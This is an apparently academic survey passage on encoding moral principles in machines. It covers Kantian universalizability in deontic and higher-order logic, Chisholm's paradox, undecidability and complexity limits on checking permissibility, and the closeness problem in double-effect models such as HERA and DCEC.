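Before a double-effect program can judge an act, somebody has to specify which acts are wrong in themselves and which results are bad. In 1785 Immanuel Kant proposed a principle that seems to need neither. According to his formula of universal law, people may act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle an agent takes itself to be acting on, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money". The formula does not mention promises, killing or harm. It rules out a maxim if willing it for everyone leads to a contradiction, which theorem provers are good at finding.

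Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine might apply Kant's principle: as a plain consistency check, as commonsense reasoning, and as something like belief revision. Working versions came much later. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives three reasons for wanting one. First, rules about acts leave out purposes, so they cannot distinguish cutting pollution out of duty from cutting it for good publicity. Second, nobody can write down every exception in advance, and a rule against causing harm forbids surgery on a willing patient until somebody adds surgery to the exceptions. Third, a machine that is simply given its moral rules cannot criticise them. The first objection does not apply to encodings that include intentions, but the second does, since an act the programmer forgot to forbid passes Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first condition.

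### Three readings of "contradiction"

In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising a repayment he knows he cannot make. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. Philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies, and *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) compares three answers.

On the logical reading, a world in which everyone makes false promises is inconceivable because the practice of promising would die out. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but not for killing, which remains possible however many people do it. On the teleological reading, an immoral maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the purpose of promises to create trust, but an agent may not care about that purpose. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which an immoral maxim defeats itself because the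 act would no longer achieve the maxim's purpose if everyone used it for that purpose.

The practical reading can explain why some killings are wrong. Suppose someone who is second in line for a job murders the front-runner. If everyone did this, the murderer would be killed next and could not hold the job. This reading also explains why the conflict is a contradiction in the agent's will. To will an end is to see oneself as using the means to bring it about. Someone who makes a false promise to get money relies on the promise as a means, while willing a world in which such promises would not get anyone money.

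### Deontic logic inside higher-order logic

A program for this test has to reason about all maxims, and maxims contain sentences. First-order logic cannot do this directly, because its "all" ranges only over objects. In higher-order logic, "all" can also range over properties and functions. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) encodes other logics in higher-order logic, using a framework called LogiKEy.

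They treat each sentence of the guest logic as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. They can then introduce each operator as a definition. For example, "necessarily p" is true at world w if p is true at every world that w can reach. In one of the deontic logics they include, "ψ is obligatory, given φ" is true if ψ holds in all the best worlds in which φ holds. With these definitions, existing programs for higher-order logic can search for proofs in the guest logic, and a model finder can look for counterexamples.

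This spares researchers from writing a new theorem prover for each logic, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote ShadowProver for theirs. It also lets them change the logic, the moral theory or the example separately. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) runs standard deontic logic and a rival on the same problem about a broken duty, and the two behave very differently. The rival, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, makes obligations depend on context. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) proves that its translation of this logic into higher-order logic is sound and complete, a guarantee that ShadowProver lacked in 2019. No program can decide every question in higher-order logic, but Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often did not hinder their case studies.

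### Kant in a proof assistant

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) adds about 100 lines to the translation of Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. The additions follow Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant's universal law. A maxim M consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G.

```
s wills M               if C holds, then s does A
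M is effective for s    s wills M if and only if G holds
M is not universalizable for s
                        if everyone wills M, M is not effective for s
axiom                   if M is well-formed and not universalizable,
                        M is prohibited
```

The model finder showed that the axiom does not already follow from Carmo and Jones's logic and that adding it causes no contradiction.

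Singh then proved that lying is prohibited, assuming that the liar's goal requires somebody to believe the lie and that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. A second proof shows that jokes are permitted, because their goal does not require belief. A third shows that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. It follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar.

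Singh found that the axiom is inconsistent if it also covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Requiring maxims to be "well-formed" is meant to exclude these, but the published definition excludes far more. It requires "if C, then G" and "if C, then s does A" to be false at every world. In classical logic, such a sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed when its circumstances always hold, its goal is never achieved, and the agent never acts on it. The sample maxim that the model finder printed has these values.

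It follows that "everyone wills M" cannot be true for a well-formed maxim, so "if everyone wills M, M is not effective" is automatically true. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, including jokes. If "permissible" excludes "prohibited", the assumptions of the joking proof cannot all be true together. The proof about the murderer is also weaker than it looks. It uses only two of its six assumptions, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door, and does not use Korsgaard's premises about belief. A definition closer to Singh's description would require the two "if" sentences to be false at *some* world, but adopting it would mean redoing the proofs and the consistency check.

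Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a system is faithful to Kant. For example, obligations must never conflict, and the system must be able to prohibit natural acts such as killing. Singh's system passes all eight, a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the bare deontic logic passes none. However, Singh used these tests while developing the system, and an axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim will easily pass the tests about prohibition.

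### Olson's logic

Olson builds the test from rules about willing and causing instead of a definition of effectiveness. The logic is called FULL, for "Formula of the Universal Law Logic". A maxim has only two parts, an act and a purpose, and its form is For(act, purpose). Olson's running example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it:

```
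M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
```

To universalise a maxim, the program replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "every", and anyone named only in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim turns into a law for all agents:

```
UL(M) = for every x: if Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)),
        then for some y: Does(x, falsePromise(y))
```

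The program then adds two sentences to its facts about the world, that Karli wills UL(M) and that Karli wills M. The maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows, and impermissible otherwise. These are the main rules for deriving one, where a is the agent:

| Rule | From | One may infer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | φ causes ψ | If φ, then ψ |
| R2 | a wills φ | a does not will not-φ |
| R3 | If φ, then ψ | If a wills φ, then a wills ψ |
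| R5 | For(φ, ψ) | φ, and a wills ψ |
| R6 | For(φ, ψ) | φ causes ψ |

R4 covers whatever an agent needs in order to will anything at all, such as being alive.

The proof about Karli also needs three facts:

- **B1:** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** Promising to repay causes someone to get travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes a false promise to anybody.

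The full proof then runs as follows:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karli wills UL(M) | The test |
| 2 | She wills that someone makes a false promise | 1, B1, R3 |
| 3 | She wills that nobody believes promises to repay | 2, B3, R3 |
| 4 | She wills that promising never causes anyone to get travel money | 3, B2, R3 |
| 5 | She wills that her false promise to Jan does not cause her to get travel money | 4, since a false promise is a promise |
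| 6 | She does not will that it does | 5, R2 |
| 7 | Karli wills M | The test |
| 8 | She wills that her false promise causes her to get travel money | 7, R6, R3 |
| 9 | Contradiction | 6 and 8 |

None of the premises contains a moral term, so the program has derived a prohibition without being given a rule against lying. Olson obtains similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone.

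### One broken promise

B3 is false in the actual world, where people break promises every day and lenders still make loans. Korsgaard was more careful, writing that people believe promises only if they are "normally true" and that a practice can survive occasional violations. Singh's premise about trust is also weaker than B3, since it applies only when *everyone* utters the falsehood.

B3 is too strong. Suppose we add to the facts that a stranger once made a false promise. B3 then implies that nobody believes promises to repay, and B2 implies that no promise can cause anyone to get travel money. A borrower who sincerely promises to repay therefore wills a means that does not work. The same contradiction follows, so FULL forbids honest borrowing as well.

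The other effect is that the proof does not need the universal law. Under R5, acting on the maxim includes making the false promise. If Karli wills M, she therefore wills that someone makes a false promise, which is line 2, and the rest of the proof follows without UL(M). On Korsgaard's account, the lie works because other people are honest and fails only when everyone copies it. With B3 among the facts, a single lie is already enough to defeat itself. (The murder proof does need its universal law, because Karli's own act does not put her in danger.)

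Olson concedes that promising survives occasional failures and that FULL needs words such as "few" and "most", which standard logic lacks. If we replace B3 with the premise that people believe promises to repay only if most of them are honest, a single lie no longer destroys trust, and the universal law has a role again. But B1 becomes too weak, because one other would-be traveller cannot make most promises false. The programmer would have to know what share of borrowers want money for travel. If most want it for rent, Karli's maxim passes the test, although the broader maxim "make a false promise to get money" might fail.

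### Willing everything that follows

Under R3, an agent who wills something also wills everything it entails. In the switch case, a bystander who wills that the trolley take the side track therefore wills the death of the man standing there. The modal encoding of double effect avoided this result by not treating everything agents foresee as intended. Olson justifies R3 by saying that agents are committed to what they know their aims entail, but the rule does not mention knowledge, so a robot that wills to give its patient penicillin also wills an allergic reaction that it has no reason to expect.

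Using R3 with ordinary facts, as line 2 does with B1, has an even stranger result. In classical logic, a true sentence follows from any sentence, so an agent that wills anything wills every fact in the premises. Suppose one of these facts is that Karli has no travel money, and she decides to earn some. By R5, R6 and R1, willing this maxim entails willing that she has the money. By R3 she also wills that she has none, which R2 rules out. FULL thus forbids her to work for the money, and more generally to pursue any goal if the premises include the fact that she has not achieved it yet. Adding times to the sentences, as the event calculus does, would remove this conflict, because she could lack the money today and will to have it next month, but she would still will every other fact.

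Restricting R3 to logical truths would remove the cause of the problem, but the false-promise proof would then fail because it applies R3 to all three facts. "Wills" in FULL is better understood as a rational commitment than as an intention. The maxim still separates the purpose from everything else, since For(act, purpose) is not closed under entailment. To combine FULL with double effect, one would have to take the agent's intended ends from the maxim and find the means in some other way.

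### Helping others in order to relax

In the third proof, Karli's maxim is to help nobody in order to have time for leisure. The premises are that everyone wills leisure and that nobody can live without help from someone else. If everyone adopted the maxim, nobody would help Karli, so she wills that she is not alive. But willing anything requires being alive, which produces the contradiction.

Olson draws the corollary that Karli is obliged to help somebody *for the purpose of having leisure*. This odd duty arises because FULL counts a maxim as obligatory if doing the opposite for the same purpose is impermissible, so the definition reverses the act but keeps leisure as the purpose. Kant instead had in mind a duty to make other people's ends one's own as far as possible. If we add the plausible fact that helping people does not give Karli more leisure, the required maxim also leads to a contradiction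 under R6, so it is both obligatory and impermissible.

R6 also brings back an objection that Korsgaard had answered. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the maxim of helping them might seem to defeat itself. She replied that the purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty fulfils it. But FULL requires the agent's act to remain a *cause* of the result. Suppose somebody else also wants to relieve Jan's poverty, and Karli's gift relieves it only if no one else gives Jan money. In the universalised world the other person gives too, so Karli's gift does not cause the relief. Her maxim is therefore impermissible under FULL, although its purpose has been achieved.

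### Killing from hatred, and Kant's second formula

The practical reading also permits some terrible acts. Korsgaard admits that it has difficulty with killing out of hatred or for revenge, since the killer may want only the victim's death, not a lasting benefit that others could take away. If everyone who hated someone killed that person, killing would still achieve its purpose. FULL would derive no contradiction and would permit the murder unless the programmer added a premise.

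Korsgaard thought that another of Kant's formulas handles such cases easily. It requires us always to treat people as ends, never merely as means. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) added this formula to HERA, their library of causal models. The programmer lists each action's goals and whom each event benefits or harms. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. Everyone it treats as a means must also be treated as an end.

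They offer two readings of "treated as a means". The narrow reading covers people affected by something that helps to cause a goal, so the agent may throw the switch in the trolley case. The wide reading covers everyone affected by any direct consequence of the act, including the man on the side track, so it forbids throwing the switch. Both readings forbid killing from hatred, because the victim's death is itself the goal.

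The formula permits some acts that double effect forbids and forbids others that double effect permits. It permits Bob to have his leg amputated to save his life, although the harm is a means, because he benefits from the goal. But it forbids Bob to give Alice flowers merely to make Celia happy, even though everyone benefits. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the same act becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen's model could not represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents. Unlike the universal law, it also requires someone to specify in advance what is good or bad for each person.

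### What the agent is doing

The universal law has a similar but less obvious need for rules about how to describe an act. Olson gives the example of describing Karli's murder of Jan as "destroying a collection of cells". The description is true, but the premises about murder do not apply to it. Everyone who wants a job could destroy some cells without anyone losing their life, so the maxim may pass. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem in 1958. In a passage that O'Neill quotes in *Acting on Principle*, she called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count" in describing an act.

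People can exploit this freedom by tailoring a maxim so that it passes. Singh mentions a maxim of lying for easy money only if one is called John Doe, which passes because so few people have that name. Olson left circumstances out of maxims to prevent such tailoring, and the universalising step removes names. But a narrow purpose can still let a maxim pass, as Karli's travel money shows.

Olson cites two philosophers who have proposed solutions. One of them, Onora O'Neill, applies the test only to the principle on which the agent really acts, not to every true description of the act. Karli wants to get rid of a rival, and no principle about cells would explain why she chose Jan. This is a good answer for people, who usually know roughly what they are trying to do, but a robot acts under whatever descriptions its planner contains. If the planner represents an action only as "move the arm to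 position 12", that description is accurate, and the universal law does not forbid the action.

Barbara Herman answers that moral judgment begins before the test. As people grow up, they learn what she calls rules of moral salience, which make them notice, for example, that an act would deceive or injure someone. A maxim has to include such features. Somebody would have to write these rules for a machine or train it to follow them, so the programmer would replace a list of forbidden acts with a list of morally relevant features. That list might well be shorter and less controversial, but Olson accepts that making it probably still takes moral intuition.

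Singh illustrates the difficulty with a military drone about to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Its maxim could be to bomb a factory next to a hospital to end the war soon, or to bomb a weapons factory for the same purpose. Both describe the mission accurately, and the formula of universal law does not determine which one the drone should test.

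## What mathematics rules out

A proof that an act is permissible guarantees its conclusion only when all its premises are true. If a hospital robot's premises include the wrong weight for a patient, the robot can make no logical mistakes and still prove that a fatal dose of morphine is permissible.

The guarantee is empty when the premises contradict each other, because every verdict then follows from them. A programmer can introduce such a contradiction with premises about duty that look reasonable.

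### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon Jones is the standard example. With O(p) for "it ought to be the case that p", its four sentences become:

```
1  O(operate)                        Jones ought to operate.
2  O(if operate, then tell)          It ought to be that, if he operates,
                                     he tells the patient he will.
3  if not operate, then O(not tell)  If he does not operate, he ought not
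                                     to tell the patient he will.
4  not operate                       He does not operate.
```

The derivation needs two principles of the logic. One lets us infer "if O(p), then O(q)" from O(if p, then q). The other rules out having both O(p) and O(not p).

```
5  if O(operate), then O(tell)       from 2
6  O(tell)                           from 1 and 5
7  O(not tell)                       from 3 and 4
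8  contradiction                     from 6 and 7
```

"Ought" governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half of the conditional in line 3. Giving both lines the same form stops the contradiction, but one of them then follows from another line, although in English none of the four sentences follows from the others. If line 2 becomes "if operate, then O(tell)", it follows from line 4, because a classical conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If line 3 becomes "O(if not operate, then not tell)", it follows from line 1, because in standard deontic logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

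A two-place operator keeps them separate. Let O(p, q) mean that q ought to hold if p does, and write "always" for a condition that is trivially true:

```
O(always, operate)
O(operate, tell)
O(not operate, not tell)
not operate
```

No contradiction follows until one adds rules for deriving unconditional duties from conditional ones. There are two natural candidates. Under factual detachment, if p is true and O(p, q) holds, then q ought to hold. Under deontic detachment, if p *ought* to be true and O(p, q) holds, then q ought to hold. With both rules, Jones ought to tell the patient and ought not to, as before.

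Using the two-place operator therefore means giving up an inference that people make all the time. Without factual detachment, one cannot conclude that Jones, who is not going to operate, should avoid telling the patient that he will. Without deontic detachment, a surgeon cannot conclude from her obligation to operate that she ought to tell the patient.

The obligation operator in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's DCEC has two places in this sense. Their rule for turning duties into intentions resembles factual detachment, since it applies when an agent believes that the condition of a duty holds. Jones believes that he is not operating, so he intends not to tell the patient. The condition of his duty to operate is "always", which also holds, so he intends to operate too. The premises are consistent, but if Jones did what he intends, he would operate without telling the patient, which violates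 the second duty. In the later version of DCEC, whatever an agent intends comes about, so it would also follow that Jones operates, which contradicts the last premise.

### When a failed search counts as innocence

A program can check whether a text is a valid proof of a given statement, so a prover could check all possible texts in order of length and would eventually find a proof if one existed. If none exists, the search never ends. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it has a proof.

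One route to this result is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, present the classic argument for an audience of philosophers and programmers:

1. Suppose that a program A always answers correctly whether any program B stops on any input.
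2. Write a program C that takes the text of a program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when its input is its own text. If A's answer is yes, C enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, C stops.
3. Run C on its own text. If A's answer is yes, C loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If the answer is no, C stops, so the answer was wrong again.

Program A therefore cannot exist. The result carries over to proofs because one can describe any program with first-order premises that imply "this program stops" if and only if it does stop. A prover that could always confirm when a statement has no proof would therefore solve the halting problem.

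Two of the conditions in the DCEC encoding require that no proof exists: F1 that the act is forbidden, and F3b that the agent intends a harm. A robot can show that an act violates one of these conditions by finding such a proof, but it has no general way to show that an act meets them.

Suppose a robot is about to give a patient a dose from batch 1 of a drug. Its premises include two rules, in which source(x) is the batch from which the manufacturer made batch x:

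```
forbidden(dose)    if contaminated(batch1)
contaminated(x)    if contaminated(source(x))
```

A prover that works backwards from its goal will try to show that batch 1 is contaminated, then that its source is, then the source of the source, and so on. Suppose the robot has time for ten such steps:

| What else the premises contain | Shortest proof that the dose is forbidden | Result after ten steps | Verdict on F1 |
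|---|---|---|---|
| The source of batch 1 is contaminated | 2 steps | Proof found | Fails, correctly |
| The batch twelve stages back is contaminated | 13 steps | Nothing found | Passes, wrongly |
| No contaminated batches | None | Nothing found | Passes, correctly |

After ten steps the robot cannot tell the last two cases apart. More time would correct the verdict in the middle case, but in the last case this prover would search forever. The example is easy to repair, because a prover that worked forwards from the known contaminations would finish quickly in all three cases. But undecidability means that for every prover, including that one, there are other premises on which it never finishes or gives a wrong answer.

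The algorithm that Govindarajulu and colleagues published for part of DCEC assumes an underlying first-order prover that returns a proof if one exists and "fail" otherwise. No program can do this for all premises. A real prover has a time limit, so "fail" can mean either that it searched exhaustively without finding a proof or that it ran out of time. Unless the programmer separates these two outcomes, a robot with a slower processor would pass F1 and F3b more often.

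The remedy is to treat running out of time as a third result and pass such cases to a human, much as Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed in 2006 for searches that reach no verdict. In an emergency, nobody may be available, so the designer must decide in advance whether the robot then acts or does nothing.

F2 and F4 require proofs, so a timeout counts against the act. But these proofs can also depend on the absence of an event, because in the event calculus, showing that a fact still holds requires showing that no event has ended it. Programmers usually meet this requirement by declaring the list of events complete.

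### Checking a whole plan

A question can also be decidable and still take too long to answer. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, moved from judging single acts to judging sequences of them, because an act that looks harmful alone may be a step towards a much greater benefit. Their plans contain only finitely many facts and actions, so a program can always reach a verdict. They proved how hard this is for six principles:

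| Principle | A plan is permissible if... | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | no harm in the final state would disappear if one left out some of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the deontological and instrumental-harm conditions, has a good goal and no bad one, and ends in a state with positive total value | co-NP-complete |
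| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any of the harms in its final state | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists usually treat this as the limit of what is practical. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take much longer. PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. If P and NP are different, as nearly all computer scientists believe, the deontological principle is the only one in the table for which a program can check every plan in polynomial time.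 A journal version of the work, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020.

The harm principles are hard to check because a program has to test combinations of actions. Suppose a plan gives a patient two drugs, either of which would damage the kidneys on its own. Leaving out just one doesn't prevent the damage, so a program that tests actions one at a time will find that neither drug causes it. To detect the cause, the program also has to test leaving out both drugs together.

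The means condition has a similar problem. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if one deletes the illumination from either action alone, but not from both. Deleting every occurrence can also fail. A lamp ends up in its original state whether one presses its toggle switch twice or not at all, so one has to delete a single press to see that the presses matter. The program therefore has to consider every subset of the occurrences.

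For the do-no-harm principle, a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets to try. At a million simulated plans per second, checking them one by one would take:

| Actions in the plan | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | About 1.13 quadrillion | 36 years |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley simulations took about a second each. At that speed, even ten actions would take 17 minutes.

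These figures are for brute force. To prove that no method is fast on every plan, Lindner and colleagues translated a known hard problem, 3SAT, into plans. The problem is to find truth values that make a logical formula true. Their plan has one action for each variable, and keeping or omitting the action represents making the variable true or false. Some choice of omissions avoids the final harm exactly when the formula has a solution. An ordinary care plan is unlikely to contain such a hard problem, and good 3SAT solvers often handle practical problems with thousands of variables.

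Checking a plan against double effect is also easier than the table suggests. Testing the means condition involves removing one harmful fact at a time, and only from the effects of actions that directly cause it. If three actions in a plan of 200 cause the same harm, there are eight combinations to try. The number doubles with each additional action that causes that harm, so it becomes unmanageable only when many actions do.

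This simple definition can miss a harm used as a means, because it removes only the effects of the agent's own actions. In the published footbridge model, pushing the man directly makes him "dead on track". If the push only put him on the track, and the trolley then killed him as a separate event, removing the effects of the agent's actions would not remove his death. The push would pass the means condition, and the plan would be impermissible only because the model also assigns a negative value to pushing itself.

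Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had sketched a faster test for planners. In their test, one effect counts as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and comes before an action that produces the second. A program can check this in one pass, but Lindner and colleagues pointed out that different actions may serve different parts of a goal. If a robot needed some harm for its morning errand, the test would also treat that harm as a means to an unrelated benefit in the afternoon.

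The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder to check because they compare a plan with everything else the robot could have done. Only 40 yes-or-no facts give about 1.1 trillion possible states, and the robot has to determine whether it could reach a better one. Planning programs often solve this same problem when they look for a plan, so the principles can still be useful even though checking them is PSPACE-complete. But a robot short of time will sometimes have to act before it can determine whether it has found the best plan.

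Under all of these principles except the deontological one, only harms in the final state count. A plan that leaves a patient in agony for hours and then relieves the pain can therefore pass all the harm tests. Lindner and colleagues solve this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true afterwards, but the programmer has to remember to add it.

### A dilemma about software

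Englert and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that some moral choices are beyond any computer. They led up to this with four trolley cases. In the first, both tracks lead to serious harm. In the second, a villainess is about to redirect the trolley towards some workers, and a bystander who could shoot her doesn't know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but it has rusted solid, so shooting her would achieve nothing. These three cases are as hard for people as for robots, because either every option causes harm or the agent lacks information.

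In the fourth case, the villainess has apparently reformed and delivers new software for the switch, along with its source code. A robot has to detain her if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it would not. The code fully determines which action is right, but no program can give the right answer for every piece of software she might deliver.

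This remains true even if she guarantees that the software always stops quickly. For any program B and input y, one can write switch software that reads a signal, runs B on y for as many steps as the signal is long, and sends the train towards the workers if and only if B stops within that time. This software stops quickly on every signal, but some signal leads to disaster exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could vet all such software could therefore solve the halting problem.

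The theorem is correct, and it rules out any single method that gives the right answer for every possible piece of software. Each individual dilemma is still decidable, because for a particular piece of software, either a program that always detains the engineer or one that always releases her gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

The theorem also does not show a limitation specific to machines. A human guard with the same printout faces the same question and has no infallible method either. If a computer could in principle simulate the guard's reasoning, the theorem applies to the guard too. Otherwise, one would still have to show that people can solve a problem that no program can. Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about human guards, so their result gives no reason to prefer one to a robot.

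A real switch controller also has limited memory, so a robot could in principle examine every state the controller can be in, although a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The dilemma depends on allowing only two options, but a railway could decline to install software that nobody has shown to be safe, without arresting its author. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Such a check is easy even when the proof is hard to find. Some safe software would be rejected because nobody had proved it safe, but a delayed installation is a smaller wrong than a fatal accident or an unjust detention.

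Their military version is harder to avoid. Terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some road convoys, and drones must destroy a convoy if and only if its software is malicious. The convoys are already moving, so the army cannot wait for a proof. But people at a control desk would face the same problem.

Englert and colleagues wanted their argument to support a ban on autonomous weapons, but worried that governments might cite it to excuse war crimes as mathematically unavoidable. The excuse would fail because the fact that every method errs somewhere does not make any particular error unavoidable. The dilemma is less striking than it looks for the same reason.

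### Ways around the limits

Designers can avoid undecidability by making the robot's world finite. Double effect already has a time horizon, and if the number of objects is also finite, a program can replace a premise about all of them with a list of statements, one for each object. A time horizon alone is not enough. The drug example does not involve time, and its search goes on because every batch has a source, so the programmer would also have to list the batches.

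DCEC's operator for common knowledge can also produce endless premises. If it is common knowledge that a drip is empty, the nurse knows that the robot knows that the nurse knows it, and so on without end. Some versions of the calculus therefore limit how deeply such operators can nest. The trolley programs and HERA avoid the problem because they calculate with fixed lists of events or variables.

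A simpler language can also help. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys how hard it is to compute with various logics. Modal logic without "all" and "some" is decidable, but checking whether a formula is true in every possible situation is generally PSPACE-complete, and adding common knowledge makes it harder still. Part of STIT, the logic of agency Bentzen started from, is undecidable. By contrast, one deontic logic from 2013 allows permissions to be computed efficiently. It also distinguishes acts that are allowed because nothing prohibits them, as in F1, from acts that some rule explicitly permits. But its rules can contain only simple statements, their negations, and statements that one of these is obligatory or permitted, so a programmer could not use it to write that a robot ought to do whatever it believes the patient wants.

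Another way to reduce computation is model checking, which checks a formula in one fully described situation instead of in every situation that fits the premises. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes Lindner and colleagues' approach to plans as model checking. Stenseke notes that model checking takes only linear time for basic modal logic. However, the robot then needs a value for every fact in its model, including facts its sensors have not determined.

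Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. The conclusion is fair if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every possible problem within a reasonable time. But these results describe the worst cases, so they leave open how well a machine could do on the problems it will actually meet. Stenseke applies the same reasoning to people, who also have limited time and memory.

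Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their encoding will run into undecidability, but are "cautiously optimistic" because software verification faces the same obstacle and often overcomes it. They cite a 2009 project that used a first-order prover to check computer memory designs. In the same year, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The proof took years of human work.

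The comparison is encouraging for anything a designer can prove before the robot leaves the factory, but less so for a robot that has to check a new situation in seconds without expert help. Verification engineers also look for a proof that software is safe, whereas an act passes F1 and F3b when the robot fails to prove a violation. A designer could bring F1 closer to the engineers' practice by listing a finite set of prohibitions and adding the premise that the list is complete. If a program can always tell whether an act is on the list, the robot can prove that an act is not forbidden, and a timeout no longer counts in the act's favour. But if the designer forgets a prohibition, the premise is false, and the robot will have a valid proof that the forgotten act is allowed.

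## Thought experiments that the encodings get wrong

A program can reason from true premises without logical error, finish in time and still permit an act that its designers would call wrong. HERA, Lindner and colleagues' library of causal models, does this in the footbridge case if the programmer describes the collision in slightly more detail than usual.

### The body and the death

Two programmers might write the footbridge case in structural equations as follows:

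```
A   on_track   := push
    five_live  := on_track
    man_dies   := on_track

B   man_dies   := push
    five_live  := man_dies
```

In both versions, the man's death has a utility of −1, the five people's survival has a utility of +5, everything else has a utility of 0, and the aim is the survival of the five. The push then passes four of HERA's five conditions. The remaining condition, as Lindner and colleagues define it, is that no bad consequence may be a but-for cause of a good one. In version B, setting man_dies to false also makes five_live false, so the death is a means and HERA forbids the push. In version A, the same change leaves five_live true, because the man's weight would stop the trolley even if he survived, so HERA permits the push.

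Version A is arguably the better description. The pusher needs a heavy body on the track and would be glad if the man survived, but that hardly makes the push acceptable.

Philosophers have collected many such excuses. Foot's explorers could say that they only wanted the fat man out of the mouth of the cave. In *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993), Fischer, Ravizza and Copp recount Jonathan Bennett's point that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. Her plan would still work if they then came back to life. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone follows a magnate's instructions to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo. He kills the zookeeper and pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal.

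The zookeeper case also exposes a drawback of DCEC, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's modal logic. DCEC rightly does not count a robot's honest mistake about an allergic patient as an intended harm. For the same reason, it does not count the zookeeper's death as intended, even though the killer can clearly see that the mammal is the zookeeper. He therefore passes the condition against bad intentions. If he killed for a reward, only the means condition forbids the act.

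Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and the acts that it is wrong to intend to a target. One way to deal with closeness is to broaden the arrows, so that intending something close enough to a death counts as intending the death. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, defends the doctrine but describes how hard it is to find a criterion of closeness. Without one, intentions are so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend a harm. Here are three candidate rules, with their verdicts on version A of the push and on the switch case:

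| Rule | Push | Switch | What the programmer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents intend whatever their intended acts make inevitable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nothing |
| Agents intend a harm if something they intend *constitutes* it | Forbidden, if such a collision constitutes a killing | Permitted | What constitutes what |
| Agents may not involve people in something that both serves the plan and harms them | Forbidden | Permitted | Whom each event involves, and what rights they have |

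Counting everything inevitable as intended is easy to program, but like the law's oblique intent, it forbids throwing the switch.

The appeal to constitution comes from FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006). He was answering Bennett and others, who charged that people apply the distinction arbitrarily and could use it to excuse one harmful act as easily as another. On his proposal, blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him, whereas bombing a factory merely causes the deaths of people who live nearby. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who reviewed the proposed solutions in 2015, objected that FitzPatrick gives no definition for classifying new cases. A programmer needs such a definition to decide whether a collision with a trolley constitutes a death or causes one, since people sometimes survive collisions. A programmer who decides that it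 constitutes a death can merge the two variables, which turns version A into version B, but the equations do not determine when to do so.

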